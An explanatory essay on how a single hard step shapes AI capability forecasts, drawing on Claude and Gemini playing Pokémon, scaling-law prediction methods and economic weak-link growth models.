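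The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their exact values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to include uncertainty in human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, though neither result explains why agents fail.

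### What data on single steps would add

Records of where each run went wrong would test the models more directly. If the failure rate falls during a task, a larger share of the runs still going should fail in an early hour than in a later one. If a hard step is the cause, repeated runs should keep failing at the same place, as they did on the hardest moves of Checkers Jumping. The records would have to distinguish mistakes that an agent later corrected from those that made it fail the task.

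Researchers could also solve one step for the agent, as An and colleagues did with short questions, and measure how much its success rate rises. Suppose an agent completes half of a set of ten-step tasks. If the steps are independent and equally hard, solving any one of them for the agent raises its success rate to 54%. In Hilton's model, with ten draws each for the task and the agent, solving the hardest step raises it to 76%, because the agent then only has to beat the second-hardest. A few hundred runs would be enough to detect this 22-point difference, if the researchers had first identified the hardest step for that agent.

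## Pokémon Red played by successive Claude models

In February 2025, a stream called Claude Plays Pokémon began showing Anthropic's Claude models trying to finish Pokémon Red, a Game Boy game from the 1990s. Finishing the game is a very long task, and viewers kept a public record of where each run got stuck and how long each model spent at each obstacle.

### The game and the harness

The player explores a small world, catches creatures called Pokémon and uses them in battles. To finish the game, the player must earn badges from eight gym leaders, get through a cave called Victory Road and beat a last group of opponents. Many of the other required obstacles are mazes, locked doors or missing items. The order isn't completely fixed, but the player can't finish without passing every required obstacle.

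The game does allow almost unlimited retries. Losing a battle only sends the player back to a place where the Pokémon can recover.

David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, runs the stream. According to Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), the harness gave the model a basic memory, the pixels on the screen, and functions for pressing buttons and moving around. Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* adds that Hershey supplied an overlay to help the model interpret the game world. He also let the model read data from the game's memory, because it often misread the screen. Claude can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a run lasting weeks it depends on its own notes.

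Viewers measure a run in turns, which they usually call steps. In each turn, the model looks at the screen, reasons, and presses one or more buttons.

### Where each model got stuck

| Model | Furthest point | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.0 Sonnet | The first house | Finding the way out |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the next four models | Three badges | The Team Rocket Hideout and the fourth gym |
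| Claude Opus 4.5 | Victory Road | Boulder puzzles, until the run ended about two weeks later |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Victory Road | Boulder puzzles, for months |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | End of the game, May 2026 | Nothing |

The four models after 3.7 Sonnet got no further than it had, though they reached the same point faster.

Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, spent about 8,000 turns circling the fourth gym in search of an entrance, although the tree it had to cut down was in plain view. It then stopped looking and went to the Team Rocket Hideout, where it spent another 9,000 turns stuck because its goal was to the right and the only way forward led left. When it returned to the gym, it found the tree almost immediately.

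The next major obstacle was Silph Co., an office building with many floors. Opus 4.5 spent 29,000 turns on the game before this building and more than 50,000 inside it. It needed a key card that was lying on the ground, but it treated items on the ground as worthless and often mistook the card for an unimportant character, even though the harness labeled such objects. After searching the same floors for weeks, it picked up the card on one visit for no apparent reason.

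Opus 4.5 got through the Safari Zone in 8,000 turns, though viewers had expected it to be harder. The Cinnabar Mansion then took 112,000 turns. Switches there open and close barriers, and the model couldn't work out which switches controlled which barriers. It also wrote mistaken information into its notes. Silph Co. and the mansion together account for about 70% of the roughly 230,000 turns Opus 4.5 had used by early 2026.

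In Victory Road, the player has to push boulders onto switches in the floor. Opus 4.5 apparently couldn't see the switches, and Hershey restarted the game when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 turns, whereas Opus 4.5 had needed at least 199,000. It couldn't reliably pick out the switches either, but it solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach. The later puzzles had too many tiles for that approach.

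Opus 4.7 could see them. It still spent nearly a day on one puzzle, even though its notes and saved screenshots showed a switch to the left. It also needed more than one attempt at the final battles and bought healing items after a close defeat.

### Vision or reasoning

The fullest account of these runs, written by viewers, attributes the difference in Victory Road to better vision. Another viewer disagreed. By that viewer's account, Opus 4.6 could see that the switch tile looked different from the others, and sometimes guessed that it was a switch. More often it took the tile for an item or dismissed it as decoration. It rarely thought of finding the right tile before moving the boulder. It once wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles, but it deleted the note while tidying its memory files.

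If this is right, the model had to notice the switch tile, work out what it was for, remember that, and plan the boulder's route to get past the obstacle. Opus 4.6 would have been weakest at one of the later steps, and better vision alone might not have been enough. Showing both models the same screenshots and asking them to find the switch would test the first step separately.

Opus 4.7's mistakes also suggest that seeing and reasoning are hard to separate. It mistook a locked door in Silph Co. for a conveyor belt, couldn't work out where to use the key card, and left. Its vision had failed, but most people would have realized that a conveyor belt made no sense there.

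### What a pass-or-fail score hides

If models are scored only on whether they finish the game, every Claude model up to Opus 4.6 scores zero and Opus 4.7 scores one. But the viewers who credited its vision for this success didn't consider Opus 4.7 a big leap over the previous two models. They thought modest improvements had accumulated until one happened to remove the last obstacle.

The largest measured gain came one release earlier, when the number of turns needed to reach Victory Road fell by a factor of more than six. Scoring models on whether they finish the game misses that gain, and so would counting badges, because both models had all eight.

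Models that pass also get the same completion score however long they take. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) timed newer models on Pokémon Blue, which is almost the same game, up to the first badge. Claude Opus 5 took 160,021 frames of game time, GPT-5.6 Sol took 283,474 and Grok 4.6 took 477,140.

The hardest step kept changing as the models improved. Opus 4.5 got past the hideout and the gym that had stopped its predecessors, but then lost far more time in buildings that no earlier Claude had reached. Opus 4.6 handled those buildings much better and still failed to finish, as in the earlier case of two hard steps. Nobody could have learned from watching 3.7 Sonnet's run that floor switches would be a problem, but a tester could have found out by starting the model from a saved game in Victory Road.

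### When persistence is enough

Because the game allows retries, a model can pass an obstacle it handles badly. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* points out that even random button presses can finish the game, given enough time.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of passing an obstacle in every 1,000 turns. It will need 100,000 turns on average, a little less than Opus 4.5 spent in the Cinnabar Mansion. It has a 26% chance of getting through within 30,000 turns and a 90% chance within 230,000, so whether the obstacle stops the run depends largely on how long the run lasts.

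Opus 4.6's failure in Victory Road is therefore stronger evidence than Opus 4.5's. Opus 4.6 had months there, while Opus 4.5 had only about two weeks, less time than it had needed in Silph Co. or the mansion, so it might have got through eventually.

Extra turns did little for 3.7 Sonnet in spring 2025 because it kept repeating the same mistake. More than 100 times, it entered a cave called Mt. Moon, got stuck, used a move called Dig to escape to the entrance, and started again. Bad notes can also trap a model this way, a problem that random button presses don't have. *On getting unstuck* asked Opus 4.7 about its favorite moments of being stuck, and the model identified a common pattern of writing down a false belief and then acting on it.

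### How much a few runs can establish

If Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had each had a 50% chance of finishing, there would still have been a 25% chance that only Opus 4.7 finished. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokemon?*, an essay from April 2025, estimates that a rigorous comparison would take at least ten full playthroughs, or perhaps a year of play. It also notes that Claude's time in Mt. Moon varied wildly between attempts. Opus 4.7's play at the switches, which viewers watched, is better evidence of improvement than the fact that it finished.

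The harness changed too. For Opus 4.7, Hershey added a tool for zooming in on part of the screen and another for saving screenshots. The zoom tool probably wasn't decisive, since the model could see the switches without it. The saved screenshots are harder to rule out. If Opus 4.6 had failed partly because it forgot what a switch looked like, saved pictures would have helped. Hershey had also made the game harder over time by removing hints about the graphics, general advice, and a second Claude that checked the first one's play. No one has run the older models in the new harness.

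Opus 4.7 could also queue more button presses in each turn, so its turn counts aren't comparable with those of earlier models. One viewer suspected that it pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress. Pressing a button several times in one turn also let it escape random battles in Victory Road more quickly, which left more room in its context for the puzzles.

Opus 4.7 avoided one trap by luck. It found the item that teaches Dig when none of its Pokémon could learn the move, and later threw the item away to make space. Using Dig to leave Victory Road would have reset the puzzles there. A viewer who pointed this out thought a reset would only have delayed the model, because its notes were good enough for it to solve the puzzles again.

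Some progress may also have come from memorization. The game is so popular that the models' training data includes many descriptions of it. Later Claude models recalled the rough locations of dungeon exits and important items, though they seemed to recall little about how to solve individual puzzles. A new model could therefore pass an obstacle because it had memorized more about the game, without being any better at exploring.

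The record also can't give a transition width, because the distance between two releases on a scale axis is unknown. Anthropic hasn't published the training compute of these models, and successive releases differ in training methods and possibly in size. The record can still show which obstacles stopped which release.

### Gemini's earlier finish

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, a year before Claude finished Red. Joel Z, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, ran the project and changed the harness during the first run. The harness gave Gemini detailed text labels and a text map. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model, acknowledges that Gemini had trouble reading the screen directly. Joel Z removed the images for part of the game, and the model played about as well without them. Poor vision could therefore hinder a model far less in that harness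 than in Claude's.

The clearest case of a harness removing a hard step came in the Team Rocket Hideout. Gemini struggled so much with a maze there that Joel Z told it directly to stay on that floor and solve the maze, but it left anyway. On April 14, he added a pathfinder, which was another copy of Gemini instructed to search systematically by checking every position one move away, then two moves away, and so on. Gemini then solved the maze. The model could evidently do this search, but hadn't done it without the instructions. A separate helper handled the boulder puzzles, including those in Victory Road.

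The first run took 813 hours. GamesRadar's *Google AI is worse at Pokemon than I was* reports that a second run, after further changes to the setup, took 406.5 hours. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 also finished Red before Claude did, in 18,184 and 6,470 turns respectively, according to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*. Those counts come from yet another harness, so they can't be compared with Claude's.

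*Research Notes* compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on the same harness and found no clear winner. It suggested, but did not test, that Gemini might have got further than Claude in the public runs only because Gemini could see a particular tree that had to be cut down to leave one city. Viewers later said that Gemini had instead memorized that the way out was through a tree on the city's east side. Under either explanation, one obstacle could account for much of the gap between two models of similar overall ability.

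Later models needed less of this help. By about March 2026, Gemini had finished Blue without the map or the ready-made helpers, though it could still write its own pathfinding programs. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, using only screenshots. Earlier Claude models had struggled with that game even with extra tools.

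### When forecasters expected Claude to finish

In spring 2025, Hershey told Engadget that Claude might need only a "tiny set of skills" to beat the game. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were also optimistic. In an early snapshot of the question *When will Claude Plays Pokemon beat the first Pokémon game?* (2025), their median date was July 13, 2025. They gave a 50% chance that Claude would finish between June 12 and September 4, and a 4.9% chance that it would take until after 2025. By a later snapshot, the estimate had moved to after the end of 2025. Claude finished about ten months after the original median date.

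Forecasts for 2026 did much better. From February onwards, the Metaculus community mostly expected Claude to finish in May or June.

The later forecasters had an easier problem. By February 2026, Claude had reached Victory Road, so they knew which obstacle remained and could watch for a model that might pass it. In early 2025, Claude had gone from failing to leave a house to winning three badges within a few releases, which made fast progress look likely, and it had not yet reached the later obstacles. But the early snapshot had only five forecasters and the later one eight, and all were predicting a single event, so the comparison is weak evidence about how well people forecast such tasks.

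In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) made a broader forecast that turned out to be cautious. It gave about an 80% chance that by the end of the year an AI would play Pokémon, or a similarly difficult game, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, with no more help than Claude's harness provided. In August, its author counted this as achieved, citing Opus 4.7's finish and Fable 5's FireRed run, which took about 50 hours.

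## Forecasting tests and where extrapolation goes wrong

The Metaculus forecasters had data from only a few runs of one game. Researchers who forecast the scores of larger models often have a *ladder*, a series of models trained in the same way at increasing sizes. They fit a curve to the smaller models' scores and compare its prediction with the largest model's score. If the smaller models all score zero, as they may when a task has one hard step, there is no trend to extrapolate. Several research groups have therefore looked for ways to measure progress in models whose scores stay at zero.

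### Finding a trend among failing models

Hu and colleagues sampled many answers to each question. Their very close predictions on the coding test came from fitting a separate curve to each question. A single curve fitted to the average was less accurate, overshooting by about 0.6 percentage points for the first series of models and 0.9 for the second. On a task of naming films from emojis, even the separate curves predicted 0.31% when the true rate was 0.26%. The extrapolations were also short, because the target model used only about 2.6 times the compute of the largest model in the fit.

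Sampling works only if the hard step sometimes succeeds. On some of Hu and colleagues' tasks, the smallest models got nothing right in 100,000 tries. That many tries is practical for a short answer but not for an agent task that takes hours. The method also doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide small improvements.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave weak models extra training instead. They took saved copies of models that did no better than chance on a task and trained them further on examples of it. Models with this extra training began to improve at an earlier stage of general training, and more examples moved that point earlier still. The researchers treated accuracy as flat until a model's general training loss falls to a threshold $E$, which depends on the number of examples $D$:

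$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C.$$

They fitted $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$, then set $D$ to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the threshold for a model without extra training. On four benchmarks, the best predictions were within 0.1 of the true threshold, in units of loss. In some cases they could predict the threshold using models trained with a quarter of the compute needed to reach it. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, this gives about 11 months' warning.

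This method predicts where improvement starts, not how fast success then rises. A hard step could also distort the prediction. The threshold will move a long way if a few hundred examples are enough to teach the step, but it will hardly move if examples don't help, leaving little to extrapolate.

The newest test covers a much wider range of compute. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models part of a worked solution, either the beginning or the whole text with some words hidden. In a third version, a stronger model influenced the choice of each token. More help raised accuracy smoothly, much as more scale did. The researchers therefore fitted one S-curve to a weighted sum of scale and help, then set the help to zero to predict ordinary scores.

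Their most detailed test used a series of models trained with $3 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ operations. On the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, models below $10^{22}$ scored close to zero. When given half the words of the solution as a hint, every model from $9 \times 10^{18}$ upwards scored above 7%. Using only models up to $10^{20}$ and help from a stronger model, they predicted the largest model's score of 25.9% to within three points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models' scores without hints gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

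These are good results for a thousandfold extrapolation, but the method needs a worked solution or a stronger model, and a forecaster may have neither for a task that no AI can yet do. The main results also exclude cases where even the largest model scored zero, so they provide little evidence about false alarms.

A hint can also remove the hard step by revealing it. If the fourth of five steps is the hard one, showing the first three leaves the success rate near zero, and showing the fourth as well makes it jump. Over hundreds of problems, these jumps would occur at different hint levels and average out to a smooth curve, but a single long task might not give a smooth curve. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect hints to help with forecasts for long agent tasks but haven't tested this.

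### How often trends hold

Ye and colleagues could explain 95% of the variance in BIG-bench scores when they held back random results, and 86% when they held back whole model families and whole tasks together. Larger models also tended to be harder to predict. One arithmetic task known for its sudden jump in scores was among the five most predictable, probably because the data already contained the same jump in other models or with other prompts. Such data can't help predict when models will pass a step that none has yet passed.

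Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed 46 tasks from an earlier study that had predicted scores from training loss. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, varied erratically, showed no trend or jumped. Their standard was strict, since they counted even a regular S-curve as a failure if it didn't fit a simple formula. But a hard step can produce an S-curve that rises late. Small changes in setup also mattered. Scores on one common-sense test followed a clean trend in one study but rose and fell in another, which used fewer answer choices, among other differences.

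Reviews from 2026 are not much more optimistic. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which replaces fixed formulas with a trained forecaster, still describes predicting task scores reliably as a challenge. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that better metrics remove some, but not all, of the irregularity. It also reports that training loss corresponds closely to ability as long as the training data stay the same. If a developer adds data to teach a hard step, the old curve may therefore no longer apply.

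An average score can also stay flat while scores on easy and hard questions move in opposite directions. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted multiple-choice questions by how well smaller models did on them. As models grew, scores on hard questions first fell and then rose, while scores on easy ones rose, dipped and rose again. The early trends roughly cancelled out, and the average rose sharply once both groups were improving.

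One hard question asked where heat "doesn't flow from". Smaller models assigned the right answer an average probability of 18%, the lowest of the four options. They assigned 29% to the answer that would be right without the "doesn't". On a question like this, a model that learns more physics but still misses the negation can do worse than one that guesses at random. So improving one step can lower the score while another step still fails.

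Wu and Lo fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, averaged them, and report that this captured the later rise well on three datasets. However, they located the start of the rise by eye using the larger models' scores, which a forecaster wouldn't have, and fitted the curves to models below that point.

### Four errors in extrapolation

The examples here all use a ten-step task whose steps fail independently.

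Average step accuracy can rise steadily while models still almost always fail the task. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must succeed. Over three generations of models, success on nine of the steps goes from 94% to 97% to 99.5%, while the tenth stays at 2%. The average rises from about 85% to 87.5% to 90%. Someone who extends that trend to 92% and assumes every step is equally reliable will expect the next model to complete the task about 43% of the time. If the tenth step doesn't improve, the true rate can't exceed 2%, so this method predicts success too early.

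Extrapolating from a flat end-to-end score can predict success on a task too late. Suppose a task has ten steps, and three successive models always fail the hardest one, while their success rate on each of the other nine rises from 60% to 80% to 95%. All three models score zero on the whole task. If testers completed the hardest step for them, they would score 1%, 13% and 63%. A fourth model that succeeds 90% of the time on the hardest step and 97% on each of the others would complete the task 68% of the time, which could not be predicted from the three zero scores alone.

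Forecasters can also overestimate progress just after a model passes a hard step. Suppose a task has ten steps, eight of them reliable. Over three model generations, success on one hard step goes from 5% to 50% to 95%, while success on the other rises only from 40% to 42% to 44%. End-to-end success then goes from 2% to 21% to 42%, a gain of about 20 points per generation. Extending that trend gives 62% for the next model, but if success on the second hard step has only reached 46%, end-to-end success will be at most 46%. Early forecasts of when Claude would finish Pokémon Red were wrong in a similar way.

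The model may also not have to do every step itself. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model gets nine of them right 98% of the time each but the tenth, multiplying large numbers, right only 1% of the time. It completes the task 0.8% of the time. With a calculator that it uses correctly 99% of the time, it succeeds 83% of the time without further training. A forecaster who waited for the model to learn multiplication would be far too late. A person could also do the weak step, though this may limit how many tasks the system can complete. If the person needs six minutes for each task, the system can complete at most ten an hour, however reliable it is.

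### The last missing part

Some people make a similar argument about AI as a whole. An AI system might have almost everything it needs for general intelligence but be of little use until developers add one small part, and its abilities would then jump. *Missing gear for intelligence*, a wiki page on the argument, distinguishes this from the idea that the last part must be a great discovery. In a broader version, an AI might be useless for AI research just below some level of ability and useful just above it, even if no part was missing. The first project to reach that level could then use its AI to pull ahead of everyone else.

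Supporters of sharp thresholds argue that John von Neumann's brain must have been built much like any other professor's, so a few small changes may have made a large difference to his scientific ability. They also note that humans differ far more from chimpanzees in what they can do than their biology might suggest. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects sudden progress, has conceded that evolution can't literally have added a missing gear to an otherwise finished machine. Each of our ancestors had to manage with the brain it had. AI developers, however, can build a system that doesn't work until the last part is in place, so evolution is weak evidence for or against sharp thresholds in AI.

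The best-known reply comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who took over the case for gradual progress from the economist Robin Hanson, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that it is usually easier to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. He therefore expects someone to build a slightly worse general AI first, which would already transform the world, so the full version will be a modest improvement on what people already have.

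The two sides disagree about how useful a system is without its last part. If that part is strictly required, the system is useless without it, and Christiano's reply fails. If a worse part would work, or a person can do that step, most of the value can arrive earlier. Suppose a research project takes ten steps of one working hour each. An AI that does nine of them almost instantly cuts the project from ten hours to about one. Automating the last step removes the remaining hour, which could be a much larger change if the AI can run thousands of projects at once.

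### Weak links in the economy

Economists use the weakest-link idea to argue for slow change. They often call it the O-ring theory, after the rubber seals whose failure in the cold destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) traces the theory to Michael Kremer, who published it in 1993.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, turned it into a model of economic growth. In a simple version, the economy's output $Y$ depends on the output $Y_i$ of each task:

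$$Y = \left(\sum_i Y_i^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}.$$

The number $\sigma$ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. As it approaches zero, total output approaches that of the scarcest task, which is the economic counterpart of the minimum rule. For any value below 1, every task is essential, and unlimited output of some tasks still leaves total output finite. Jones and Tonetti mostly use $\sigma = 0.3$.

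They then ask what would happen if machines could do some tasks in unlimited quantity. If those tasks now account for a share $s$ of all costs, output grows by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}.$$

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited software would raise output by only about 1%. The table shows the formula's results for larger shares, again with $\sigma = 0.3$.

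| Share of today's costs automated | Output compared with today |
|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 times |
| Half | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times |
| 99.9% | 19 times |
| All | No limit |

The first row is Jones and Tonetti's rough estimate for automating all cognitive work. Most of the gain comes at the end of the table, so in this model too, the last missing part limits output. The results depend heavily on $\sigma$. At $\sigma = 0.75$, automating the same third of costs would multiply output by 3.4.

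In the full model, automation also speeds up the discovery of new ideas, which leads to more automation. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth in income per person rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones (2026) put growth in the faster scenario at 13% by 2040.

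The slower scenario shows why extrapolating from economic statistics is risky. Jones and Tonetti ran it three times, assuming in turn that machines eventually do every task, that 3% of tasks always need people, and that the share done by people shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The first assumption eventually leads to explosive growth and the second to very slow growth, but the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

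The historical data behind these simulations are rough. The researchers asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks had been automated and when, and they call this measurement "heroic". Halving the automation rate lowers their minimum estimate of how much faster machines have improved than workers from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Weak links may also slow AI's harms less than its benefits. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that if a chain needs every link, breaking one can do a lot of damage. Someone who uses AI to attack the financial system doesn't have to wait for AI to automate the rest of the economy.

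### Jobs that change all at once

Weak links can cause sudden change within a single workplace. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies jobs in which the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better, which changes how much the firm would gain by automating those too. A firm may therefore automate nothing for a while and then automate several tasks together, even though the machines improve smoothly.

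Gans and Goldfarb also warn against judging a job by the average share of its tasks that AI can do, which is like extrapolating from a model's average accuracy per step. Jones gives the example of radiologists. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because the job involves more than reading scans. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) adds that the gains from AI also depend on how the automated tasks are arranged in a workflow.

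### One threshold or many

In both the last-missing-part argument and the weak-link models, a required step can hold everything back. They differ mainly in how many such steps they assume and when AI passes each one.

Suppose an economy has 100 jobs, and AI can do all but one step of each. If the missing steps are all different and AI learns them at an even pace over 20 years, it automates five jobs a year, so the economy changes gradually even though each job changes abruptly. Now suppose the missing step is the same for 60 of the jobs, such as handling objects as deftly as a person. In the year AI learns that step, it automates about 62 jobs. How abruptly the whole economy changes therefore depends on how many jobs share a missing step.

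The blog Bayesian Investor, which criticizes the weak-link models, argues that general-purpose AI, combined with general-purpose robots, would remove most of the remaining human weak links within a few years of each other. It expects such robots around 2030 and annual growth of at least 30% by 2040. The weak links left would be things like energy supply rather than human labor. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) adds that Jones and Tonetti's model spreads new ideas across all tasks, whereas firms would have strong reasons to direct innovation at the bottlenecks. It also suggests including digital workers in the model, since their numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce.

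These objections are mainly about timing rather than the mathematics. Jones and Tonetti's own model produces explosive growth if machines can do every task, so someone who expects machines to reach that point by 2030 could use the model to predict fast growth. The evidence from puzzles and Pokémon suggests that as models get past one hard step, they meet a different one. But all of this evidence comes from tasks on a screen, so it doesn't show whether a single advance in robotics would let machines do many kinds of physical work at once.

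### What to measure

For a single task, a forecaster can learn most from three measurements: the success rate at each step, the success rate on the whole task when testers supply the hardest step, and the success rate at the next-hardest step. Suppose a model completes a ten-step task 1.4% of the time, and separate tests show that it gets the hardest step right 3% of the time, the next-hardest 60% and each of the other eight 97%.

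Success rates on individual steps show which step is hardest, and repeating the tests on several models shows how fast they are improving at it. If the previous model succeeded on 1% of attempts at that step and the current one succeeds on 3%, the odds of success have about tripled. At that pace, the success rate would reach 50% in about three more generations, provided that it follows a logistic curve and each generation brings a similar increase in scale. Measuring rates this low takes several hundred attempts at the step, but these usually cost much less than attempts at the whole task.

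Testers can then supply the hardest step, as An and colleagues did for short questions, to see how much the success rate would change if the next model could do that step itself. If the steps are independent, success should rise to 47%. A result of only 15% would suggest the model has trouble combining the steps or the testers have missed one. A result near 60% would mean the remaining steps tend to fail in the same attempts.

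After that, the next-hardest step sets the limit. If the next model completes that step 60% of the time, its end-to-end success rate can't exceed 60%, even if it does everything else perfectly. Testers should also check whether a tool or a person could do either of the two hard steps, and repeat all the measurements on each new model, because its hardest step may differ.
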